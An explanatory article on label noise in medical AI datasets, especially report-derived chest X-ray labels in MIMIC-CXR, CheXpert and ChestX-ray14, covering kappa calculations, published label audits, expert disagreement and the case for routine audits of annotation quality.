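# Label noise in medical AI research and the case for routine audits of annotation quality

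## What is a label in medical AI, and what would it mean to audit one?

In medical artificial intelligence (AI), a label is the answer recorded for one case, such as a diagnosis, a grade, a score, or an outline drawn round a tumour. To build a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers gather thousands of X-rays, label each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and adjust the program (the model) until its answers come close to the labels. They then test the model by comparing its answers with the labels on cases they kept out of training. An annotator is the person or program that assigns the labels. A clinician who assigns them by examining the images is called a reader.

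Labels are often wrong, and any difference between a recorded label and the condition it should record is usually called label noise. One proposed remedy is a label audit for every clinical study that uses deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), in which researchers check a sample of the study's labels and publish what they find. What an audit can find depends on how the labels were produced.

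### One chest X-ray, from report to test score

A patient with a fever and a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma had a chest X-ray at a Boston hospital to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found clear lungs and ended the written report with "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). The X-ray and report were later added to MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays. A program called the CheXpert labeller then labelled the X-ray by searching the report for names of findings and words that negate them, and nobody looked at the image again. The program missed the negation, so the recorded label is "pneumonia". *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives this case as an example of an automated labelling error.

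Suppose developers now train a model on this X-ray. The model takes in the pixels and returns an estimated probability of pneumonia, say 0.1, which is sensible for clear lungs. The training procedure compares this estimate with the label, which counts as 1, and computes a penalty. The most common formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer, so the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. With the correct label, it would have been −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the penalty, so lungs like these will score slightly higher for pneumonia next time. One such label among hundreds of thousands hardly matters, but a program that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again wherever radiologists use it.

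If the same X-ray is in the test set, the cases that developers keep out of training to measure performance, its wrong label distorts that measurement. The model returns 0.1, but the label is positive, so the developers count a missed pneumonia. They would count a worse model's 0.8 as correct.

Rafferty and Rajan point out that developers often score models only against automated labels. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, for instance, one rule-based program labeled both 115,449 training images and 29,318 test images from CheXpert, Stanford Hospital's public collection. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* avoided this. MIMIC-CXR has no expert-verified labels, so the paper trained a model on that dataset's report-based labels and tested it on 668 records from CheXpert's official validation and test sets.

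### Where labels come from

Most labels in the big public X-ray collections come from radiologists' reports, because these already exist. A report-derived label is one that software extracts from a report without anyone looking at the image again. Negation is a typical source of error, as in the Boston case. The software can also mark a finding when the report describes its opposite. In *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, a test of programs that write reports, the CheXpert labeller marked an enlarged heart in 393 generated reports from one configuration, mostly because of wording that described a normal heart size.

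When a radiologist writes "cannot exclude effusion" (fluid around the lung), the labeller can record "uncertain", and the research team then has to decide how to count it. Teams have chosen differently, so the same sentence can be treated differently from one study to another. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer* counted uncertain findings as negative. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* left them out. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, counted them as positive.

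Reports also leave out findings. A radiologist writes to answer a colleague's question and may not mention an enlarged heart that has looked the same for years. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists reviewed a set of CheXpert images, and the researchers looked for findings that at least one of them saw but the original report did not mention. The omission rate reached 43.8% for enlarged hearts.

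A reader who labels the image directly doesn't have to rely on the report, but gets tired. *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection*, a paper on quality control of heart scans, attributes shortfalls in human scores to mislabelling during long and extremely tedious work. Readers who label for research also usually lack the patient's history, which a radiologist on duty would have.

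Hospital diagnosis codes, which largely serve billing, can also produce wrong labels. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, reconstructed the labels of a published set of 29,083 radiographs. A keyword search through the titles of the codes had generated these labels. For "fracture", the most frequent match was "age-related osteoporosis without current pathological fracture". "Lung cancer" matched a malignant tumour anywhere in the body, and only 14.4% of the patients labelled positive had a primary tumour of the lung or bronchus. Codes for family history and for screening counted as disease. Each patient's labels also came from a single admission and were copied to all of that patient's X-rays, some taken years apart. When Bui and colleagues applied the same keyword rule to each X-ray's own admission,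 at least one of the eight labels changed for 36.8% of the radiographs.

A reference standard is the method that decides what counts as the right answer in a study, such as a biopsy, a panel of readers or a written report. Pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, is often the strongest reference standard available, but it still depends on a pathologist's interpretation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes errors in cancer datasets as affecting some disease states more than others, with high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal but not yet invasive tissue) and invasive cancer as the examples. In endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, researchers often treat surgery and tissue samples as the truth, but *The problem with the ‘truth’* points out that people differ in how they interpret those as well.

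Treatment sometimes makes a label unknowable, even one based on a later outcome such as survival, which seems to need no interpretation. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studied patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody can find out whether that patient would have recovered. Entering "no recovery" as the label records the doctors' decision. Resuscitation researchers describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a pessimistic forecast makes it less likely that anyone will observe a recovery. A follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), examines how to evaluate a predicted probability of recovery when the outcome is permanently missing.

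Large language models are the newest tool for extracting labels from radiology reports. This used to require a custom-trained program for each task, whereas a general language model needs only the report and a suitable instruction (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*, 2025). Such a model may well handle negation better than keyword rules do, but it still works from the report, so its labels omit any finding the radiologist left out. That is a good reason to check the labels against the images. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 chest radiologists from four countries did this for a language model's labels, with three radiologists reviewing each study.

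### Random, class-dependent and case-dependent noise

Statisticians classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. If that chance doesn't depend on anything, the noise is random. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* gives the example of a tired annotator who occasionally assigns a class more or less arbitrarily.

Label noise is class-dependent when the chance of an error depends on the true class. This happens when an annotator misreads the definition of one class, or when hospital records are wrong more often for patients with a disease than for those without it. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compared recorded diagnoses of gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, with a validated source. The records missed 564 of 3,952 true cases, giving a label sensitivity (the share of diseased cases labelled diseased) of 85.7%. They wrongly listed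 the disease for 771 of 33,699 women without it, giving a label specificity (the share of healthy cases labelled healthy) of 97.7%. Despite the high specificity, the false entries made up 18.5% of all positive labels, because women without the disease outnumbered those with it by more than eight to one.

Case-dependent noise also varies with the individual case, because some images are easier to get wrong. Karimi, Dou and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning with noisy labels*, worked with MRI scans of people with tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease that causes brain lesions. An experienced annotator outlined the lesions. Two annotators then reviewed 12 of the scans together, in four sessions, until they found nothing new. The first annotator had found 306 lesions and missed 68, about 18%. The missed lesions tended to be smaller, fainter and farther from their neighbours. Training on the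 first outlines gives a model few labelled examples of the lesions that are hardest to see, and a test set outlined by the same annotator would do little to reveal this weakness.

### Four problems under one name

Karimi and colleagues called label noise "elusive and not easy to define". Part of the difficulty is that the term covers at least four problems, which need different fixes.

The simplest kind of label error is a slip, where an annotator who could have given the right answer gives a wrong one through fatigue or haste. A second look is usually enough to correct it.

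An extraction error is a wrong label taken from a correct document. With the Boston X-ray, the software extracted the wrong label from the radiologist's correct report. Better software helps prevent these errors, and anyone who reads the report can spot them without seeing the image.

Some labels record the wrong thing. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues had radiologists review MIMIC-CXR studies and found 1,066 that showed an enlarged heart but were labeled negative for it. Only 55 of the original reports explicitly denied the finding, and the other 1,011 did not mention it. Even perfect extraction software would produce the same labels, because they record what a radiologist chose to write down. The billing-code labels that Bui and colleagues traced have the same defect. A code for a family history of cancer may be accurate, but it does not show that the patient has cancer.

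Real disagreement is the hardest of the four to call an error. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists in Cambridge label the same 650 X-rays without reports or patient histories. A senior radiologist settled their conflicts (a set procedure for this is called adjudication) and attributed many of them to the missing history. Lung opacity is a broad term for any whitish area, and consolidation is a narrower one. Without knowing whether the patient had a fever or heart failure, one reader may stop at the broad term while the other commits to the narrow one. A case is indeterminate when competent experts cannot reliably place it in either class from the information available. Adjudication still gives such a case a label, but it does not make the image any clearer.

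### Kappa

To measure disagreement, researchers rarely rely on the plain percentage of cases on which two annotators agree, because most cases in medicine are negative and two people can agree on those without much skill. They use kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept the same share of positives and negatives. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when $p_o$ equals $p_e$.

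Take two readers and 100 cases.

| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 2 | 4 |
| Reader A: negative | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 cases, so $p_o$ is 0.92. Each reader calls 6 cases positive and 94 negative. If they handed out those answers blindly, both would say positive with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 and both negative with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836. Together that makes $p_e$ = 0.8872, and

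$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.8872}{1 - 0.8872} = \frac{0.0328}{0.1128} \approx 0.29$$

The readers agreed on 92% of cases, but kappa is 0.29 because, as the table shows, they agreed on 2 of the 10 cases that at least one of them called positive. Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. If the readers had agreed on 46 positives and 46 negatives and disagreed on the other 8, with each reader calling 4 of those positive, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

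A high kappa does not prove that labels are right either, because annotators can agree closely about a report that is a poor guide to the image. The Cambridge radiologists also labelled the written reports, without the images. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a clash between "positive" and "negative" more than one between "positive" and "uncertain". The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on whether a report described consolidation, with a kappa of 0.94, but the kappa between those report labels and the adjudicated image labels was about 0.22. In a second set of X-rays, from MIMIC-CXR, even two sections of the same report (the detailed findings and the closing impression) gave labels that matched poorly, with an average kappa of 0.31 over four findings.

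### The 2024 recommendation

Karimi and colleagues were early in treating label noise as a problem for medical AI. They wrote that researchers in medical image analysis had largely overlooked the work on it elsewhere in machine learning, and they urged careful analysis of its effects. For *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) searched four databases up to December 2023, retrieved 172 articles and kept 60, all on diagnosis or prognosis. They concluded that medical researchers had by then caught up on methods for handling label noise, but used them almost only in papers about label noise itself. They therefore recommended "considering label noise as a standard element in medical research", including in studies on other subjects.

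They mainly want such studies to change the training. As first steps, they suggest loss functions that rise less steeply when the model's prediction and the label differ, lower weights for suspicious cases, and training that starts with the easy cases. All of these aim at a model that tolerates wrong labels. They say much less about measuring the errors. They call clean evaluation data crucial for studies that do not focus on noise, and they mention that programs for detecting wrong labels could also help estimate how many there are. An audit is a natural next step, but it goes beyond their main advice.

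Another limit of the review is that Wei and colleagues searched for terms such as "noisy label" and "uncertainty" and selected 60 papers because they deal with label noise. Their statement that mainstream research rarely manages label noise is plausible, but showing how rarely would require a sample of ordinary studies.

Later authors have come closer to asking for audits. Rafferty and Rajan propose that experts validate representative subsets of a dataset to estimate its rate of mislabelling. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues want researchers to check labels against expert readings before they develop a model.

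### What a label audit is

A label audit is a planned check of a sample of labels against a better reference standard, ending in a reported estimate of label quality. The sample can be small. For *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a study of software that works out the order of events in hospital notes, a physician reviewed 200 labels produced by a set of rules and judged 160 correct (80%, 95% confidence interval 73.9% to 85.0%). The researchers published the figure and told readers to interpret the model's scores as agreement with the rules rather than with experts.

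"Better" is the hardest part of the definition to meet, because the standard an auditor needs depends on the kind of error. An auditor who compared the Boston X-ray's label with the written report would have found the extraction error at once. The same comparison would miss all 1,011 enlarged hearts that radiologists had left unmentioned, because the label and report agree. Only someone who looks at the images can find those. Even a panel of radiologists may be too weak a standard if the question is whether the patient had pneumonia, rather than whether the image suggests it.

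Cleaning a dataset, unlike auditing it, means finding wrong labels and correcting them, so it makes sense to begin with the most suspicious cases. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* ranks cases by how likely the label is to be wrong and how hard the case is to label, and corrected labels up to four times as effectively as random selection. Such a ranking alone can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. If experts re-examine the 200 most suspicious labels and find 120 wrong, the 60% error rate applies only to those 200. An auditor draws cases at random, or with known probabilities, so that the sample can represent the whole dataset, and may not correct any labels. In *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, researchers drew 200 random cases from their test set and found that 8 of them,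 or 4%, needed a correction. They concluded that their scores might slightly understate the models' real performance.

A team can both audit and clean a dataset. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues first measured the errors, then built a new set of 2,072 X-rays with expert labels. But a cleaned dataset still needs an audit, because the programs that pick out suspicious labels generally assume that errors are rare, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents outside medicine. Where errors were frequent and followed a pattern, a model trained on the labels learned the pattern and gave the wrong labels high confidence. Someone therefore still has to check a random sample of the labels the program did not flag.

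## How often are medical labels wrong, and how often do experts merely disagree?

In August 2026, Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues published an audit of MIMIC-CXR, a standard research dataset of chest X-rays from Boston. Their radiologists identified 1,080 enlarged hearts, a common finding, and only 14 of those had a matching label. The count is sound, but it describes an unusual set of X-rays, and other checks of public X-ray labels have produced very different numbers.

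### The 2026 audit of MIMIC-CXR

The team began with 14,200 X-ray examinations that radiologists had relabelled. They kept every examination with an enlarged heart and matched these to examinations without one on age, sex and eight other characteristics. That gave 2,160 examinations, half of them with an enlarged heart. All the patients were in hospital but were not transferred to intensive care, and none of the images came from portable bedside machines. The radiologists looked at every available view, often a front and a side view, and also had the written report.

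With 14 of 1,080 enlarged hearts labelled positive, label sensitivity was 1.3%. Only two of the other 1,080 studies had a positive label, so label specificity was 99.8%. Labels and radiologists agreed on 14 + 1,078 = 1,092 studies, or 50.56%. Because half the cohort was positive, a program that always answered "no enlarged heart" would have reached 50%, and kappa comes out close to zero:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.5056 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.011$$

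MIMIC-CXR has labels from two programs, the CheXpert labeller and NegBio, which gave identical results for enlarged hearts. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because both programs searched the same section of each report for the same list of phrases (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*).

Agreement was better for pleural effusion (kappa 0.319, 95% confidence interval 0.190 to 0.447). For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, kappa was 0.120. A radiologist probably has more reason to mention fluid that may need draining than a heart that has been enlarged for years.

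Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues attribute nearly all the missed enlarged hearts to reports that did not mention the heart's size. For 979 of these, they rely on the label "No Finding", which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, intended for images without any pathology. That label can be wrong, however. Johnson and colleagues took labels from a report's closing impression whenever there was one (83.2% of reports), so the programs would have missed a large heart that the radiologist described only in the detailed findings. They also had a radiologist label 687 reports by hand, in a sample chosen to include many abnormal cases, and "No Finding" was correct only 38% of the time it appeared. Some of the 979 reports may therefore mention an enlarged heart after all. Better software could recover those cases, but not the ones where the radiologist left it out of the report.

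### What the 1.3% applies to

Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues also write that radiologists saw an enlarged heart in "nearly half" of the studies labelled No Finding (979 of 1,998). The team built the cohort to be half positive, so this share doesn't apply to all No Finding X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. Of the 14,200 examinations they started from, 1,080 (about 7.6%) showed an enlarged heart. If the remaining 13,120 had the No Finding label about as often as the matched negatives did (1,019 of 1,080), then roughly 7% of the No Finding studies in that pool showed an enlarged heart.

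The choice of the 14,200 examinations matters even more. Johnson and colleagues report that 17.2% of studies in MIMIC-CXR as a whole have a positive label for an enlarged heart and 33.0% are labelled No Finding. In the audit cohort, the figures are 0.7% and 92.5%. The team kept every X-ray in the pool with a positive label, so the pool must have contained very few X-rays whose reports mentioned an enlarged heart. The restriction to standard front views doesn't explain this, because Rafferty and Rajan had 5,737 such images with a positive label even after discarding part of the collection to balance the classes. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues acknowledge that their cohort has almost no positive labels but do not say why.

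So most of the studies checked in the audit were labeled as having no enlarged heart. Label sensitivity in the whole collection must be much higher than 1.3%. Johnson and colleagues count 39,094 studies with a positive label. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 20 such labels from MIMIC-CXR, and one accepted 80% of them and the other 95%. If 80% of all 39,094 are right, the labels correctly identify about 31,000 enlarged hearts. Even on the implausible assumption that every other study in the collection showed an enlarged heart, label sensitivity would be 14%.

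The paper also does not report how often the audit's own radiologists agreed with one another. Whether a borderline heart counts as enlarged is a matter of judgement, and reports use phrases such as "top-normal" for these hearts. Without that figure, nobody can tell how many of the 1,066 missed hearts were obvious and how many were borderline. The radiologists could also read the reports. A report that described a normal chest may have discouraged them from calling the heart large, which would make the audit's count too low. A history of heart failure could have had the opposite effect.

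Some indirect evidence suggests that the radiologists were consistent. A model trained on their labels was tested on 308 X-rays it had not seen, and it scored the enlarged heart higher than the normal one in about 85% of possible pairs. It could not have done this if the labels were arbitrary. But the radiologists could have been consistently wrong, since the model would also have had a pattern to learn if they had all called hearts large too readily.

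The audit shows that report-derived labels can omit almost every case of a visible finding in some groups of patients. Using X-rays labeled this way to develop a model would train it to classify large hearts as normal.

### Earlier checks of CheXpert and ChestX-ray14

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) made a less selective comparison, using the 500 studies in the test set of CheXpert, the Stanford collection. Five radiologists had labelled the images without seeing the reports, and their majority vote served as the reference standard. Another radiologist labelled the report impressions without seeing the images, so software errors could not affect these labels. The majority vote identified 151 enlarged hearts, and the report label was negative for 101 of them, or two-thirds. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization* reported an omission rate of 43.8% for the same finding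 in another set of CheXpert images. Both rates are high but well below the 98.7% in the MIMIC-CXR audit.

Jain and colleagues calculated each kappa twice, once with uncertain reports counted in the labels' favour and once against. For enlarged hearts it lay between 0.29 and 0.34, for pleural effusion between 0.51 and 0.61, and for tubes, pacemakers and other devices it was 0.74. They then asked a radiologist to go through the mismatches with the image, the full report and both sets of labels to hand. The reasons turned out to be mixed:

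- In one study, the report described the enlarged heart under "Findings" but not under "Impression", which was all that the person labelling the report could see.
- In another, the original radiologist had overlooked an effusion, so the report itself was wrong.
- For a widened central shadow of the chest, 223 images were positive and the reports negative. Most of these were probably not errors at all. The instructions for labelling reports were to mark only the most specific finding, so a report with an enlarged heart got no mark for the broader category.
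- For effusion, 65 images were negative and the reports positive. Many of those reports described fluid that had "decreased" since an earlier X-ray, and the five readers had no earlier X-ray to compare.

In the last group, the report may well be more accurate than the panel. The radiologist on duty knew where the fluid had been, while five experts looking at a single image could agree and still miss a small remnant. An auditor who assumes the panel's reading is always the better reference standard would record these cases as label errors.

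*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared reports with fresh image readings for 1,000 chest X-ray studies. In 194 of them, the report was labelled abnormal but the radiologists who reviewed the image found nothing wrong. Experts who reviewed selected cases found few outright mistakes, most of which the paper attributes to fatigue. Poor positioning, shallow breaths and objects such as clothing or nipple rings also affected what readers could see.

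Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, reviewed 50 cases from each class in ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Even on a lenient count, the share of labels that the images supported ranged from 14% for emphysema to 94% for hernia. For Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019), radiologists reviewed about 37,000 images from two collections, including ChestX-ray14, partly to reduce the errors that text extraction had introduced.

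All these checks treat the new reading as the standard, which is reasonable only if the reader is consistent. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*. A thoracic radiologist sorted 200 images from ChestX-ray14 into "no finding" and "abnormal", and later sorted them again. The two readings matched on 92% of the images, but they agreed with the public labels on only 67.5% and 65%. The radiologist's inconsistency is far too small to explain that gap, so either the labels were wrong or they meant something different.

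Some of the disagreement over "No finding" labels in ChestX-ray14 probably comes from how the label is defined. It means that an X-ray shows none of the dataset's 14 listed findings. As Jang and colleagues point out, a patient with a cavity left by tuberculosis could have that label, but no radiologist would call the X-ray normal.

A radiologist read 200 CheXpert images twice, agreeing with 81% of the labels on one reading and 77% on the other. But the two readings reportedly matched each other on only 56% of the images. That figure can't be quite right, because with two categories and those rates of agreement with the labels, the readings must match on at least 58%. Jang and colleagues suspect that blurry images caused the inconsistency. Whatever the cause, readings that differ this much can't establish which labels are wrong, and a single reading would not have revealed the problem.

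### Why no single error rate holds

A 2025 check by Rafferty and Rajan best shows how much the rate depends on the finding. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. They recorded whether they agreed with the label and, if not, what they would have put instead. Each cell below gives the share of labels the two radiologists accepted.

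| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

The radiologists accepted 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels in a sample that had the same number of images for each label. In the version of MIMIC-CXR that Rafferty and Rajan used to train models, No Finding made up 45% of the labels and lung cancer 4%. Weighting the same judgments by those proportions raises the totals to 69% and 73%. An overall error rate for MIMIC-CXR therefore depends on the mix of findings sampled, and the rates for individual labels are also rough because each is based on only 20 images.

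The lung cancer row also has a definition problem. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert have no label for lung cancer, so Rafferty and Rajan used "lung lesion" instead, on the advice of a consultant radiologist. Because a lesion can be harmless, some of the labels that the radiologists rejected were probably correct as "lung lesion".

The labels for enlarged hearts did well here but very badly in the 2026 audit because the two checks measured different things. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists looked at X-rays with a positive label and mostly found a large heart. The 2026 audit started with X-rays that showed a large heart and checked whether they had the label. A program that rarely marks a finding, but is usually right when it does, will pass the first check and fail the second.

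This also helps to explain why the two teams blame different causes. Misread negations produce false positive labels, as with the Boston patient whose report ruled out pneumonia. When Rafferty and Rajan compared the disputed CheXpert labels with the original reports, the report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases, and they concluded that extraction errors were a major source of noise. Omissions produce false negatives, so anyone who checks only positive labels will see few of them. Only 20 images per collection were labelled No Finding, and the radiologists rejected three to five of each 20, most often in favour of an enlarged heart or an effusion.

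The two radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study disagreed on 24 of the 120 MIMIC-CXR images and 23 of the 120 CheXpert images, about 20%. In nearly all of these, one accepted the label and the other saw no abnormality or couldn't make it out. Both rejected the label more often than they disagreed. The paper's counts are not fully consistent, but they imply that this happened for 36 to 47 images in MIMIC-CXR and about 50 in CheXpert. Disagreement between experts was common in this sample, but it does not explain most of the rejected labels.

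### Eleven consultants and sixty patients

Chest X-rays are a fairly favourable case, because a label such as "enlarged heart" refers to something that is either in the picture or not, but many medical labels record a judgement. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied one such label with 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severe instability of the heart and circulation). Each record consisted of six numbers: the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, the oxygen the patient was breathing in, blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate.

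The answers differed widely. One consultant put 2 of the 60 patients in the middle category, C, and 6 in the worst, E. Another put 22 in C and 1 in E. Sylolypavan and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.383 on the Glasgow data.

They then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. Half the records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, with pairs ranging from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for the patients who left alive and 0.267 for those who died. Two hospitals that built their models on different consultants' labels could therefore get different answers about the same patient.

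The size of the effect is uncertain. Sixty records are very few for training a model with five possible answers, so some of the divergence may come from the models rather than the consultants. The consultants had rated how ill each patient was, but the test treated A as a forecast of discharge within the hour and E as a forecast of death. Few of the training labels were E. Agreement also rose when the researchers used five hourly readings per patient and allowed milder scores to count as forecasts, with Fleiss' kappa reaching 0.294 for discharge and 0.579 for death.

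Low agreement among medical experts is also common elsewhere. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite kappas of 0.34 for pathologists classifying growths in breast tissue, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.38 for specialists reading brain-wave recordings. In one study, annotators looking for pneumonia in written chest X-ray reports had a kappa of only 0.085. Kappas from different studies are not strictly comparable, but with agreement this low, one expert's label would be a weak standard for checking another's.

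### The objection that there is no true label

The reference standard in an audit may be just another expert's opinion. When experts disagree, it is unclear why that opinion should count as better than the original label, and the "error rate" may only measure how often two doctors disagree. Some machine-learning researchers go further and argue that differences between annotators' labels are information worth keeping, an idea known as human label variation.

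Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that when two doctors disagree and a third decides, the result should count as one more expert's opinion, since a different third doctor might have decided differently. They also point out that if two experts split on whether a disease is present, a coin toss is bound to match one of them. The two Glasgow consultants who used category C so differently had both labelled consistently enough for a model to reproduce their answers well, which suggests two stable ways of judging patients. Sylolypavan and colleagues warn that such differences, which a majority vote would erase, may be "valid and clinically useful".

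Sylolypavan and colleagues also question whether there is a "super expert" whose answer should settle disputes, but their evidence is thin. They did not know which consultants were senior, so they tested whether models that reproduced their own consultant's labels well also did well on the outside data. The correlation was 0.51, which with 11 consultants is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. It is also weak evidence about seniority.

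The objection is right about some labels, but it doesn't make audits pointless. If an audit has several readers, it can measure the disagreement itself. Elangovan and colleagues provide a simple way to use that measurement. Let $p$ be the share of experts who choose the majority answer for a case, so that a split of three to two gives $p$ = 0.6. If a further expert behaves like the others, that expert will match the majority with probability $p$. Across groups of cases with different levels of agreement, where group $k$ has $n_k$ cases, the expected share of matches is

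$$E(\text{match}) = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,p_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

They tested this on CheXpert's 500 test studies by comparing three other radiologists' readings with the majority vote of the five radiologists who set the standard. When at least four of the five agreed, the three matched the majority 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the three matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

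The formula gives an audit a baseline. Suppose five readers label 100 images and agree unanimously on 60, split four to one on 25 and three to two on 15. A sixth reader should match the majority on about 60 + 20 + 9 = 89 images, though chance alone could easily put the number anywhere between 84 and 94. If the dataset's existing labels match on 88, they are about as good as another expert's, but if they match on only 60, they have a problem that ordinary disagreement can't explain. With only one reader per image, $p$ is unknown and the comparison is impossible. The missing agreement figure in the MIMIC-CXR audit creates the same problem.

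Repeat readings help separate slips from indeterminate cases. Sylolypavan and colleagues propose showing annotators some cases twice, without telling them, to find those who contradict themselves. An annotator who gives an unusual answer once and the usual answer the next time has probably made a slip. When two annotators each repeat their own answer but disagree with each other, they are applying different thresholds or rules. If most annotators change their answers on the same image, "indeterminate" is probably a more accurate label than either class.

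The kind of disagreement matters for outlines, too. Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, examined six sets of medical images, most with outlines from several annotators. Annotators disagreed about where an edge lay, whether there was an object to outline, and what class it belonged to. A difference of a millimetre at the edge of a tumour could be ordinary variation, but a tumour that one annotator left out deserves a second look. The strength of agreement behind the consensus outlines also varied between sets. Annotators agreed closely on photographs of the retina, for example, but less closely on lung scans.

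Finally, auditors can keep every reader's answer instead of publishing only the final label. Ervik, Rødde and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of a Deep Learning Model for Mediastinal Lymph Node Station Classification*, did part of this when three specialists judged which structures a model had relied on in 3,131 ultrasound images. All three specialists agreed on 81.6% of the images, two of the three agreed on 15.1%, and none agreed on the other 3.3%. The researchers calculated kappa (0.529) from the independent answers, before the specialists met to settle the remaining cases. Had they published only the final labels, all 3,131 would have looked equally certain. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a model's results separately for each level of expert agreement, which is possible only if the individual answers are kept.

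### Where an audit cannot settle the matter

The formula above treats the majority answer as correct, so if five readers all miss a nodule hidden behind the heart, it scores their wrong answer as certain. Such cases have a true answer, but finding it takes a better test rather than more readers. For their own Korean dataset, Jang and colleagues checked each X-ray against the patient's CT scan nearest in time, which shows the chest in cross-section. This kind of check is also a reply to the strongest form of the objection, because if two radiologists disagree about a faint shadow on an X-ray and a CT scan from the same day shows a nodule, one of them was wrong.

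Some labels can't be checked against a more reliable test. No laboratory measurement can show whether a Glasgow patient should have been labelled B or C. Survival can't show it either, because a very ill patient may recover under good care. An audit of such labels can measure how much the consultants disagreed and whether each was consistent, but not how often they were wrong.

Labels are even harder to audit when experts dispute the definition of a condition, as Sylolypavan and colleagues say they do for sepsis, a leading cause of death in intensive care. If a hospital labels patients under one definition and an auditor checks them under another, their labels may differ even though neither made a mistake. Adding readers or repeating the readings won't resolve these differences, since everyone may be applying their own definition correctly. The auditor can state which definition the labels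 follow, check whether the annotators applied it correctly, and count how many labels would change under the alternative. Choosing which definition a model should learn is a medical decision, and it may depend on whether doctors want the model to warn them early or to confirm a diagnosis.

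## What do wrong labels do to a study's reported results?

Wrong labels in a test set can raise or lower a model's published score, depending on whether the model tends to be wrong on the same cases as the labels. The size of the change depends on how often the labels are wrong and how common the disease is.

### When the errors are independent

Like labels, a model has a sensitivity and a specificity. Researchers who don't know for certain which patients have the disease must calculate the model's from the labels. This gives an apparent sensitivity (the share of positively labelled patients whom the model flags) and an apparent specificity (the share of negatively labelled patients whom it does not flag).

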